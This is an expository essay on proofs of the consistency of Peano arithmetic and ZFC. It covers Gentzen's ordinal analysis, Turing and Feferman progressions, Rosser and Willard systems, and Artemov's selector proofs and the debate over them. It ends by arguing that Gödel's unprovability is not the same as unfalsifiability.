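Gentzen published his proof in 1936 and a clearer version in 1938. Rathjen describes the later version as using two primitive recursive functions. One assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA. The other turns any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal.

The second function simplifies the derivation. For example, if a derivation uses induction to obtain A(5), the function can replace the induction with five applications of modus ponens, starting from A(0) and using A(0) → A(1), A(1) → A(2) and so on. Other steps remove detours, such as combining A and B into "A and B" and then inferring B again. These changes can make a derivation much longer, so the proof measures progress by an ordinal rather than by length. The ordinal can fall while the derivation grows, just as (0, 1,000,000) is smaller than (1, 0).

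Suppose that PA proves a contradiction. Applying the second function repeatedly would then give an endless sequence of derivations with ever smaller ordinals. PA is therefore consistent if no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. PRA proves this implication, so that condition is the only assumption that goes beyond PRA.

By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀ if PA is consistent. However, it does prove induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, in the usual notation. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explains why these proofs do not combine into a proof for ε₀ itself. The proofs for ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on require induction for formulas with more and more quantifiers, and no single formula of PA can represent them all.

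Logicians disagree about whether the assumption of induction up to ε₀ is finitary. William Tait placed the limit of finitary reasoning at ω^ω, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ by finitary means. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki, who considered the certainty of such reasoning "essentially a matter of personal psychology".

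Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, went further in a 2010 lecture and said he seriously suspected PA might be inconsistent. He objected that Gentzen had justified his induction only by calling it self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for it, and that his argument is an ordinary induction by the usual standards of mathematics. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove their graph minor theorem, and nobody seems to have rejected the theorem for that reason.

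Chow's reply defends the proof convincingly, but it does not make the proof finitary. Gentzen replaced one assumption with another that is easier to understand. PA allows induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers, whose meaning a sceptic may find obscure. Gentzen's assumption concerns only computable sequences of finite expressions.

### Proofs from a model

There is a much shorter proof that PA is consistent. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. ZFC can formalise this argument because it can construct the set of natural numbers and define truth for arithmetical sentences. PA cannot formalise the argument, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

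The argument needs only a small part of ZFC. Its main assumption is that every arithmetical sentence is either true or false, however many times it alternates between "for every" and "there is". Voevodsky doubted this, because no program can determine which of these sentences are true. Someone who shares his doubt will prefer Gentzen's proof. If the assumption is accepted, the model shows that PA is sound, which is stronger than showing that it is consistent.

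Chow also describes a proof that Harvey Friedman announced in 2015. Friedman aimed it at people who accept infinite sets but think logicians' induction principles are unnaturally strong. He starts from a weak system and adds the familiar principle that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. If PA is inconsistent, so is this system.

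To prove ZFC consistent in the same way, one needs a structure that satisfies all its axioms. An inaccessible cardinal, which is a kind of large cardinal, provides one. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and every union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, has size less than κ. If κ is inaccessible, the sets that one can build up from the empty set in fewer than κ stages satisfy every axiom of ZFC. So ZFC with the axiom "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves Con(ZFC).

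Unlike Gentzen's system, this theory contains the one whose consistency it proves. Its proof will not persuade anyone who doubts ZFC, and the lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* include an exercise on why. The theory also cannot prove its own consistency. Set theorists would use still larger cardinals for that. Franzén says that consistency proofs for ZFC all rest on essentially the same thought, that the axioms are true and therefore consistent.

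Such proofs are still useful for comparing theories. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, ranks a theory T no higher than a theory U if a weak base theory proves that the consistency of U implies the consistency of T. Logicians can construct pairs of theories that this ranking leaves incomparable, but the known examples are all artificial. The theories that mathematicians have adopted for other reasons, from weak arithmetic to large cardinals, all seem to be comparable with one another. Nobody has explained why, partly because there is no precise definition of a "natural" theory.

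### Adding consistency again and again

If we accept PA, it seems reasonable to accept Con(PA) too, and then the consistency of PA + Con(PA). In his doctoral work, published in 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when this process continues. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with Con(Tₙ) as a new axiom. Combining all these theories gives T_ω, adding Con(T_ω) gives T_ω₊₁, and so on through further ordinals.

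Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem of some version of T_ω₊₁. There are different versions because to write down Con(T_ω), one must choose a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and different programs give different sentences. So the result doesn't show that one can discover all such truths just by adding consistency statements.

Let P be a true Π1 sentence, that is, a true statement that every number passes a certain check. Turing's trick, in simplified form, is to choose a program that lists the axioms of T_ω but adds 0 = 1 if it finds a number that fails the check. Since P is true, no number fails, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω. PA can prove that if P were false, the listed theory would contain 0 = 1, so the consistency statement for this program implies P. But one must already know that P is true to know that the program lists only acceptable axioms.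 Turing wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value".

Georg Kreisel found a similar trick for ordinals. His ordering lists the natural numbers as usual, unless some number k codes a derivation of a contradiction in T, in which case k and all larger numbers go at the end, in reverse order. If T is consistent, this is the usual order, with length ω. If T is inconsistent, the sequence k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on is an endless countdown. Assuming that every countdown in this ordering ends therefore amounts to assuming Con(T). So an ordinal does not by itself measure how much a consistency proof assumes. Gentzen's result is informative because he used a natural notation for ε₀, with no information about PA hidden in it.

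In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with a stronger reflection principle: for each formula A(x) and each number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n) is true. He showed that adding this principle repeatedly, along suitably chosen orderings, proves every true sentence of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs and determines how long the orderings must be. For a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", length ω + 1 is enough. Here too, the choice of ordering already contains the information that the theory seems to gain.

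Feferman also studied progressions that exclude such tricks by allowing an ordering only after an earlier theory has proved that it is a well-ordering. Starting from PA, these progressions go far beyond ε₀ but stop at the ordinal Γ₀. He developed two other methods for working out what someone who accepts PA ought to accept, and both lead to the same arithmetical theorems. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, takes this agreement as strong evidence that the methods capture everything implicit in accepting PA. A single formal system proves all these theorems, so Gödel's theorems apply to that system too.

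### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

Even a completely convincing proof of Con(T) would not show that everything T proves is true. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent, even though that axiom is false. The same holds for PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

If a consistent system containing Q proves Con(T), then T is therefore consistent, but T may still be consistent even if such a system proves that it is inconsistent. The way to settle that T is inconsistent is to derive a contradiction in T, and anyone can check the derivation.

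Franzén illustrates the problem using Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If ZFC is consistent and proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true, because it is a Π1 sentence. But consistency alone does not rule out ZFC proving that a counterexample exists when none does. To rule this out, we must also assume that ZFC is 1-consistent.

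### Can we know that mathematics is consistent?

Franzén argues that ZFC's inability to prove its own consistency would prevent us from knowing that mathematics is consistent only if nobody could know an arithmetical sentence to be true unless ZFC proved it. He sees no obvious reason to believe this, though people often draw the skeptical conclusion because ZFC contains all ordinary mathematics. One could equally say that we know ZFC to be consistent, and that Gödel's theorem shows we know something ZFC does not prove. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel made the related point that anyone who sees with certainty that some axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so cannot claim that those axioms contain all of mathematics.

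A sceptic will ask how we know that the axioms are correct. Chow answers that every proof assumes something, so the demand for a proof of each assumption never ends. This was clear long before Gödel and applies to every theorem, not only to consistency. The consistency of PA is a proved theorem by the usual standards of mathematics, and anyone who adopts stricter standards loses other results as well. Chow imagines a strict formalist, for whom mathematics is only the manipulation of meaningless symbols. This formalist cannot conclude from the proof that √2 is irrational that a computer search for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b² will never succeed.

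Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, took doubts about arithmetic seriously enough to look for a contradiction. About a year after Voevodsky's lecture, he announced that he had found one in a small fragment of PRA. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

Raatikainen thinks the answer depends on the theory. He regards the evidence for the consistency of elementary arithmetic as overwhelming, and says we can perhaps even call its consistency mathematically certain. For ZFC with some of the largest cardinals, the only evidence is that the axioms seem to describe a coherent idea and that nobody has yet derived a contradiction. Even distinguished logicians, including Frege, Church and Quine, have proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Quine's 1940 book included a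 proof of Gödel's theorem for its own system. Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false.

Raatikainen's distinction seems right. PA has several consistency proofs that start from quite different assumptions, and someone who rejects all of them must also give up a good deal of ordinary mathematics. ZFC has no comparable support from simpler principles. Franzén concedes that there will most likely never be an argument for its consistency that most mathematicians regard as definitive, because ZFC already formalises all the reasoning they consider unproblematic. Mathematicians can still have good reasons to believe that ZFC is consistent, including their understanding of the axioms and long experience of using them. But these reasons are weaker than a proof from simpler principles would be, and Gödel's theorem explains why no such proof is available.

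### What remains of Hilbert's program

Raatikainen concludes that if a single formal system captures finitary mathematics, Gödel refuted Hilbert's program in its original, fully general form. Finitary methods cannot prove the consistency of strong theories. Strong theories also prove Π1 sentences that finitary methods do not. PA, for example, proves Con(PRA). Sergei Artemov has argued that Con(T) does not correctly express what Hilbert wanted to prove, but on the usual reading the original goal cannot be achieved.

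More limited versions have succeeded. If a theory F that contains PRA proves Con(T), then F also proves every Π1 theorem of T. Gentzen's proof therefore shows that PRA with his assumption about ε₀ proves every Π1 theorem of PA. Anyone who accepts that assumption can use PA freely to prove such sentences, which is the kind of justification Hilbert wanted for infinitary methods.

Logicians have extended Gentzen's method to stronger theories by using larger ordinals. In the mid-1990s Toshiyasu Arai and Michael Rathjen reached a substantial part of second-order arithmetic, the theory of numbers and sets of numbers that Gödel had tried to prove consistent in 1930. Walsh wrote in 2021 that the method had not yet reached the full theory.

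Much of mathematics does not need the full theory. Sieg (1998) reports in *Proof theory* that the bulk of classical analysis can be carried out in theories that are conservative over PA or parts of it, meaning they prove no arithmetical sentences that PA does not. One such theory, ACA₀, adds to PA the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas define. Adding its definable sets to any model of PA gives a model of ACA₀, so ACA₀ is consistent if PA is. A consistency proof for PA therefore also establishes the consistency of the analysis that ACA₀ covers.

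## Whether another statement of consistency can be proved from within

The second theorem shows that a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove the particular sentence Con(T), but T might prove some other sentence that also means "T is consistent". Candidates are easy to construct, and *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* gives a crude one that nobody would accept as a consistency proof. A sentence is provable* if T proves it and it is not 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the provable* sentences are exactly the ones T proves. T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable* because the definition excludes it.

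### Rosser's predicate

The provability predicate that Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen the first theorem is a less obvious case. A number p is a Rosser proof of A if p codes a derivation of A and no smaller number codes a derivation of not-A. If T is consistent, it never derives both a sentence and its negation, so the code of every derivation is a Rosser proof.

T is Rosser-consistent if 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. T has a derivation of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k. A derivation of 0 = 1 whose code is larger than k is not a Rosser proof, because k is smaller and codes a derivation of the negation. If T is consistent, Q proves case by case that no number up to k codes a derivation of 0 = 1. So Q proves that T is Rosser-consistent, and so does T if it contains Q.

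The same proof works for many inconsistent systems. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that 1,000,000 is odd. Written with strokes, this axiom has more than a million symbols, so every derivation that uses it has a code far above k. Q therefore proves that the new system is Rosser-consistent, even though the system is inconsistent.

One could still accept only sentences that have a Rosser proof. One would then never accept both A and not-A, even in an inconsistent system. But one could no longer rely on modus ponens, because one might accept A and "if A, then B" and still have to reject B when a refutation of B has a smaller code than any proof of B.

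### Extensional and intensional results

In 1960 Solomon Feferman described the first incompleteness theorem as extensional and the second as intensional. The proof of the first needs a formula that gives the right answer for each particular pair of numbers, no matter how it does so. The truth of the second depends on how the formula defines provability. Two formulas can be true of exactly the same numbers and yet yield different consistency statements, only one of which T proves.

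Feferman's own example keeps the usual notion of a derivation and changes the definition of an axiom. Let A*(x) mean "x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA up to x are consistent". If PA is consistent, all its axioms satisfy A*, and PA can prove this for each particular axiom, because it can prove that each particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. PA also proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that satisfy A*. A derivation of 0 = 1 would use only finitely many of them. Let x be the one with the largest code. By the definition of A*, the axioms up to x are consistent, so the derivation cannot exist. The proof works only because the definition of an axiom already contains the claim to be proved.

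Feferman also showed that no such example exists if the definition of the axioms has Σ1 form, meaning that a search can confirm that something is an axiom. A* does not have this form, because no search can confirm that a set of axioms is consistent. The usual definition of PA's axioms has Σ1 form, and Con(PA) follows the ordinary definition of a derivation step by step. Together, these facts are the main reason for taking Con(PA) to express consistency.

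The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has questioned this reading of the theorem since 1979. According to *Uniformity of Consistency*, the central issue is whether the three derivability conditions are essential to formal provability or just one convenient way of formalising it. Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post on a logicians' mailing list, recalls that Detlefsen's argument relied heavily on Rosser predicates, and did not find that it had identified anything unsatisfactory about Con(PA). Detlefsen is right that the derivability conditions need a justification, but the case for Con(PA) does not rest on them. We cannot learn from Rosser-consistency whether a derivation of 0 = 1 exists, as the system in which 1,000,000 is odd shows.

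### Theories too weak for the theorem

One can also keep the standard consistency statement and weaken the theory. The computer scientist Dan Willard has constructed such theories since the 1990s. He uses the diagonal lemma to add an axiom to the effect that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. The second theorem implies that adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent system, but Willard showed in 2001 that some weaker systems stay consistent.

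These systems have subtraction and division as basic operations, and they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. If they prove that every pair has a sum, they can establish consistency only for restricted kinds of derivation, which avoid detours through complicated formulas. Systems that cover ordinary derivations cannot prove that every pair has a sum either. The proof of the second theorem combines derivations into longer ones, whose codes are larger numbers. A theory that cannot prove that those larger numbers exist cannot carry out that proof.

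Each of Willard's systems has an axiom stating that the system is consistent. It can therefore prove its own consistency in one line, but that proof is no evidence that it is consistent. The evidence is Willard's argument, which uses a stronger theory, that adding the axiom does not introduce a contradiction.

In 2019 the logician Fedor Pakhomov published a more natural example of a theory that proves its own consistency, a weak theory of finite sets with no self-referential axiom. The theory proves that each particular finite set built up from the empty set exists, but any finite number of its infinitely many axioms hold in some finite structure. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and a finite structure has a last number, so the theory cannot prove that every number has a successor. Some such weakness is unavoidable, because Pavel Pudlák had already shown that no consistent theory proves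 its own consistency if Q can be translated into it. Q can be translated into both PA and ZFC, so these examples don't help someone who wants to use either.

### Consistency as a series of claims

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA and its derivations unchanged but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express consistency. He first circulated a proof of the consistency of PA in PA in 2019. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) presents the version that the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published in 2025. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) surveys the work that followed.

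Write C(n) for the sentence "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov takes the consistency of PA to be the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. PA proves every member of this series, because it can check any particular number by calculation. (If PA is inconsistent, it proves every member anyway.) But this observation comes from outside PA, so Artemov asks for more. He requires a selector proof, which has two parts:

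- The selector is a computable function s that, given any n, outputs a derivation of C(n) in PA.
- The verifier is a derivation in PA of the sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a derivation of C(x)".

Both parts are finite, and a computer can check whether a given pair is a selector proof. The format resembles Hilbert's plan for consistency proofs.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already use selector proofs without calling them that. One of his examples is complete induction, the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. Logicians say that PA proves this principle, but PA has no single sentence that covers all properties. Instead, they have a recipe that proves the principle for any formula A(x) by applying ordinary induction to the formula "A holds for every number below x". The recipe produces a different derivation for each formula,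 and PA can verify that it always works.

Another example uses the theory T_ω from the previous section, which contains PA, Con(PA), the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on. Any derivation in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some earlier theory Tₙ. The sentence Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of T_ω, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked what is wrong with this as a proof in T_ω that T_ω is consistent. Artemov answers that nothing is wrong. It is a selector proof, and it does not conflict with the second theorem because it does not derive Con(T_ω).

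### Partial truth predicates

PA can prove some consistency statements. Andrzej Mostowski's reflexivity theorem of 1952 states that for each n, PA proves the consistency of its first n axioms. So no finite number of PA's axioms imply all the others, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency.

The proof uses partial truth predicates. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but there are formulas that define it for sentences up to a given complexity. If every quantifier in a sentence has a bound, as in "for every x below 100", one can find out by calculation whether the sentence is true. A sentence that puts "there is an x such that" in front of a formula of this kind is true if some number makes the formula true, and arithmetic can express that too. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds one quantifier to the definition. This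 gives a sequence of longer and longer formulas Tr₁, Tr₂, Tr₃ and so on. For each sentence A up to level n, PA proves

Trₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

In particular, PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true in the sense of any Trₙ.

Artemov's selector uses these formulas as follows. Given a derivation D in PA with code d, it writes out a proof in PA with these steps:

1. Choose n large enough for Trₙ to apply to every formula in D.
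2. Prove that each axiom used in D is true in the sense of Trₙ.
3. Prove that each rule of inference leads from true formulas to true formulas, so every line of D is true in this sense.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense.
5. Conclude that D does not end in 0 = 1, which is C(d).

This is the earlier argument from the truth of PA's axioms, which PA can carry out for any one derivation but not for all of them at once. Writing down the proof for a given derivation requires no open-ended search, so the selector is a primitive recursive function. The verifier is PA's proof that this function always produces a derivation of the right sentence.

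Mostowski's theorem is harder to prove in one respect, because it covers all derivations from a finite number of axioms, which can contain formulas of any complexity. The usual proof therefore first shows how to remove detours from a derivation, so that a single truth predicate is enough.

In *Uniformity of Consistency*, Harald Grobner extended the construction to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). The selector collects the finitely many axioms that a given derivation uses and writes out a proof in ZF that they are consistent, which implies that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. This works for any theory that has a mechanical method of proving each finite part of itself consistent.

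*Uniformity of Consistency* distinguishes three grades of uniformity in a consistency proof for T. At the lowest, a single computable function outputs a derivation in T of each member of the series, by any method. At the middle, the function must do this by proving that the axioms used in the given derivation are consistent. At the highest, T proves the single sentence Con(T), and this is the only grade the second theorem excludes.

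### Why the verifier does not yield Con(PA)

The verifier proves that for every x, PA proves C(x). Con(PA) is the statement that C(x) holds for every x. PA proves the first statement but not the second, which is possible because of non-standard numbers.

If PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) has a model. In this model, some non-standard number c satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1", so Con(PA) is false. All members of Artemov's series are still true in the model, and so is the verifier's sentence. The selector maps c to another non-standard number s(c), which satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of C(c)" in the model, even though C(c) is false there.

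PA cannot get from "PA proves C(x)" to C(x) for all x at once without a reflection principle, which it lacks. It needs no such principle for particular numbers. For any given number t and sentence A, PA proves "if t codes a derivation of A, then A". If t does code a derivation of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can show this by calculation, and the conditional follows again. Gödel pointed this out in a 1938 lecture, published only in 1995. Selector proofs therefore add no new theorems to PA, because every member of a series with a selector proof already has an ordinary derivation.

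One can add the missing step to the system as a rule. Joseph Shoenfield studied a rule that lets one infer "for every x, F(x)" when a computable function outputs a proof of each F(n). PA with this rule proves Con(PA), but it is a stronger system than PA. Artemov sees a similar pattern in Bryan Ford's 2026 work on grounded arithmetic, a system in which some sentences may be neither true nor false. Ford adds an inference rule that strictly extends the system, then uses it to derive a single consistency sentence.

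### Compact and non-compact proofs

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) identifies which selector proofs the second theorem excludes. A selector proof is compact if PA can prove that all the derivations the selector outputs use axioms from one finite fragment of PA. Gadsby shows that the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves the single sentence "for every x, F(x)".

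If PA proves the single sentence ∀x F(x), the proof uses only finitely many axioms, and every F(n) follows from them. Conversely, suppose PA proves that a finite fragment W proves every F(x). PA can prove the reflection principle for W using a partial truth predicate, so PA also proves that F(x) holds for every x.

The second theorem therefore excludes every compact selector proof of the consistency of PA. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) presents this as the answer to the logician Lev Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs the theorem prohibits. Artemov's own selector is not compact, because derivations with more complex formulas require higher truth predicates, which require more and more of PA's induction axioms.

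In the Bern talk *Two Models of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) restated the second theorem as saying that the consistency of PA is not provable within a finite fragment of PA. When consistency is expressed as a single sentence, this is no weaker than the usual version, because every ordinary derivation uses only finitely many axioms.

Gadsby also shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent", a result that goes back to work by Aleksandar Ignjatović. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had noticed in 2019 that, as a consequence, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. PA does have selector proofs of the consistency of some slightly stronger theories. Anton Freund and Pakhomov found examples by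 adding slow consistency to PA. Slow consistency is a weaker version of Con(PA) that PA also cannot prove.

If W is T itself, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves. Gadsby declines to judge Artemov's philosophical claim, but this special case is a reason to doubt that a selector proof of a theory's own consistency is very informative.

### Selector proofs for an inconsistent theory

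In April 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised this doubt in a more concrete form. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov 2019) quotes Heck's message in full and replies to it. Heck considers the statement "for every n, T proves that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in T", and shows that the weak theory IΣ₁ proves this for every T that contains Q. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code such a derivation. If T is consistent, n does not code one, a calculation confirms this, and Q can reproduce the calculation. The argument never assumes that T is consistent, so it applies even to PA with the added axiom 0 = 1.

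Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal. Artemov's paper had discussed the property that Heck analysed, but only to reject it as an account of consistency. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's proof is an informal proof of the same property and can easily be formalised as one.

Artemov agrees that the formal part is not enough. He describes a fake selector that follows Heck's argument. Given a number x, it checks whether x codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. If x does not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector extends that derivation by a few lines to derive C(x) from the contradiction. PA proves that this function always outputs a derivation of C(x). Artemov accepts the result as a proof of the series but not as a proof of consistency, because the selector would still output a derivation of C(x)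 if x coded a real contradiction.

According to Artemov, the fake selector lacks a "contentual" proof, meaning ordinary mathematical reasoning about what derivations are and why none of them ends in 0 = 1. The formal version then only has to certify that this reasoning used no assumptions beyond those of PA. Artemov answers the complaint that this requires an informal judgement by pointing out that the standard view requires one too. Logicians who reject Rosser's consistency statement and accept Con(PA) also rely on their understanding of what the two sentences mean.

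The comparison is only partly fair. Once we agree that Con(PA) means that PA is consistent, we can accept any proof of it in a system we trust. With selector proofs, agreement about meaning is not enough, because the fake selector and the real one prove exactly the same sentences. Even if some number d coded a derivation of 0 = 1, Artemov's selector would not expose the contradiction. It would still output a formally correct derivation of the false sentence C(d), since an inconsistent PA proves everything. All the evidence that PA is consistent therefore comes from the contentual proof.

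That proof assumes the axioms of PA are true, one level of complexity at a time. Someone who doubts induction for formulas with many quantifiers will object to the second step of the selector, where PA proves the truth of an induction axiom using that same axiom. Artemov acknowledges that the value of the proof depends on how much one trusts PA. He claims only that someone who already trusts PA can establish its consistency without accepting a new principle.

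This is correct for any given derivation, but not for all derivations together. To conclude from the verifier that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, one must also accept that C(n) is true whenever PA proves it. PA proves that this reflection principle is equivalent to Con(PA). Most people who trust PA will readily accept the principle, but they are then accepting Con(PA), as they did before Artemov's proof.

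### What logicians already knew

Chow objected in March 2019 that logicians had long known this kind of result. For example, for any finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF proves that the set has a model, and similar methods show that PA proves the consistency of arbitrarily large fragments of itself. Chow did not think Artemov had added a new philosophical insight.

*Uniformity of Consistency* traces part of the mathematics to a 1986 paper by Pudlák on bounded consistency statements, which are statements that no derivation of a contradiction has length at most m. A proof that checked every text up to that length would grow exponentially with m. Pudlák showed that PA and ZF can prove these statements about themselves with proofs whose length grows only polynomially with m. For any particular n, one can derive C(n) from such a proof by choosing m large enough. Pudlák's result is more precise than Artemov's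 in that it also limits the length of the proofs.

In his reply to Chow in the thread *Forward*, Artemov compared consistency with the principle of induction. PA expresses induction through an infinite scheme of axioms, not a single sentence, and nobody concludes from this that PA lacks induction. He argued that one should likewise accept a consistency proof that treats each derivation separately, even if the separate proofs do not combine into one.

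This is a good defence of selector proofs as a legitimate kind of proof, but it is less convincing for consistency. Mathematicians have to state induction as a scheme because a single sentence about all formulas would require a truth predicate, which arithmetic does not have. Consistency can be stated in a single sentence, because a program can check whether a number codes a derivation of 0 = 1.

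The general notion of a selector proof and Gadsby's results about it are new. In particular, the distinction between compact and non-compact proofs exactly describes what happens when PA proves every case of a claim, and proves that it does so, but does not prove the claim itself.

### Whether Con(PA) is too strong

Artemov replaces Con(PA) mainly because, in a non-standard model, its "for every x" covers non-standard numbers as well as ordinary ones. Consistency concerns only actual derivations, whose codes are ordinary numbers. He concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than the consistency of PA, and that the unprovability of Con(PA) does not show that consistency is unprovable.

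Heck (2019), in *Forward*, asked what understanding Con(PA) could mean other than understanding it in its standard interpretation. In that interpretation, the variables range over the natural numbers, and Con(PA) is true exactly when PA has no derivation of 0 = 1. Artemov replied that the sentence's interpretation depends on the model. But this is true of every general statement in PA, including "for every a, a + 1 = 1 + a". Non-standard models exist because the axioms of PA fail to exclude them, which does not affect what Con(PA) means.

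Artemov can answer that the difference is harmless when PA proves a general statement, because the statement then holds for ordinary numbers too, and that it matters only for claims of unprovability. If so, it matters for every such claim. Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of Goodstein's theorem, because each starting number requires induction only up to some ordinal below ε₀. By Artemov's standard, PA would therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, and Kirby and Paris's result that PA cannot prove it would need the same correction as Gödel's. One can use "prove" this way, but the word would no longer distinguish proving every case from proving the general claim.

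Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, tries to show within PA that consistency amounts to the series, but the formal part of the argument supports the opposite conclusion. Artemov uses the truth predicate Tr₁ to write "every sentence in the series is true" as one sentence of arithmetic. PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), which represents consistency in the argument, so PA cannot prove it. The series is weaker than Con(PA) only as a list of separate sentences, and as a list it adds nothing to PA.

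The appeal to Hilbert is also uncertain. Artemov claims only that Hilbert worked as if consistency were a series, not that he explicitly defined it as one. Hilbert's method takes derivations one at a time, and he read general statements about numbers as claims about any given numeral. But PRA expresses such a statement with a variable and proves it once for all numerals. A proof of C(a) in PA with a variable a would give Con(PA) in one further step, so the second theorem excludes it. Hilbert wrote in 1934 that Gödel's result shows only that consistency proofs for stronger systems must use the finitary standpoint in a sharper way. That remark fits Gentzen's 1936 proof at least as well as it fits Artemov's.

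## Why unprovable does not mean unfalsifiable

Many people outside the field of logic read Gödel's theorems much more broadly than logicians do. They think Gödel showed that every system of thought contains or rests on claims that nobody can prove or test, so science and mathematics ultimately depend on faith, as religion does.

Careful statements of this view are hard to find, because people mostly express it informally and in passing. Franzén reports in *Gödel on the net* that people invoked the theorem daily in online newsgroups, including ones about politics, religion, Malaysian culture and hip-hop. Some blogs develop the idea at greater length. Marshall writes in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* that any system able to express mathematics relies on something outside it that "you have to assume is true but cannot prove", and concludes that a logical universe must have a source outside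 itself. Briggs concludes in *The Biggest Mistake In Science Applied To Universe As Simulation* that "Faith is at the bottom of everything". Raatikainen quotes similar passages from books. For example, the physicist Paul Davies suggested that mystical insight may be the only way past the limits of science and philosophy, and Michael Guillen wrote that one can accept an unprovable truth only as "an article of faith".

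Most of these writers discuss proof and don't mention testing. Guillen comes closest to equating "unprovable" with "untestable", because accepting something purely on faith leaves no role for evidence.

The popular reading is correct that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some sentences, and that a proof of its consistency needs an assumption the system does not prove. But it does not follow that evidence has no bearing on the sentences it leaves undecided.

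### Observation and derivation

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark of empirical science. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he defined it as a relation between a theory and "basic statements", which report particular facts, such as "there is a black swan on this lake". These include all conceivable statements of this kind, true or false, that do not contradict themselves. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one basic statement and is compatible with at least one. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the report of a black swan and is compatible with the report of a white one.

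A falsifiable theory need not be false. For Popper, a theory is falsified only when scientists have accepted reports of a reproducible effect that contradicts it. He also conceded that a theory's logical form does not settle whether it is falsifiable, because its defenders can always add an auxiliary hypothesis or accuse the experimenter of lying. He therefore added rules of method, such as accepting an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable.

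Independence is a relation between a sentence and a set of axioms. It depends on which derivations exist, and observation plays no part in it. A sentence can therefore have either property without the other, or both, or neither:

- In Newton's theory of gravity, it is a theorem that a lone planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse. Astronomers could observe a planet that does not.
- 1 + 1 = 2 is a theorem of Q, and no observation conflicts with it.
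- "The angles of a triangle add up to 180°" is independent of Euclid's axioms without the parallel postulate. As a claim about triangles made of light rays, it is falsifiable by measurement.
- The continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. By itself, it conflicts with no observation report.

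Independence also changes with the axioms. Gödel noted in 1931 that his sentences are undecidable only relative to one system, as the logician Rachael Alvir points out in Wolchover's (2026) column, *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* PA + Con(PA), for example, proves Con(PA) in one line. Adding that axiom does not make a contradiction in PA any less likely, just as adopting "all swans are white" as an axiom does not change the colour of any bird.

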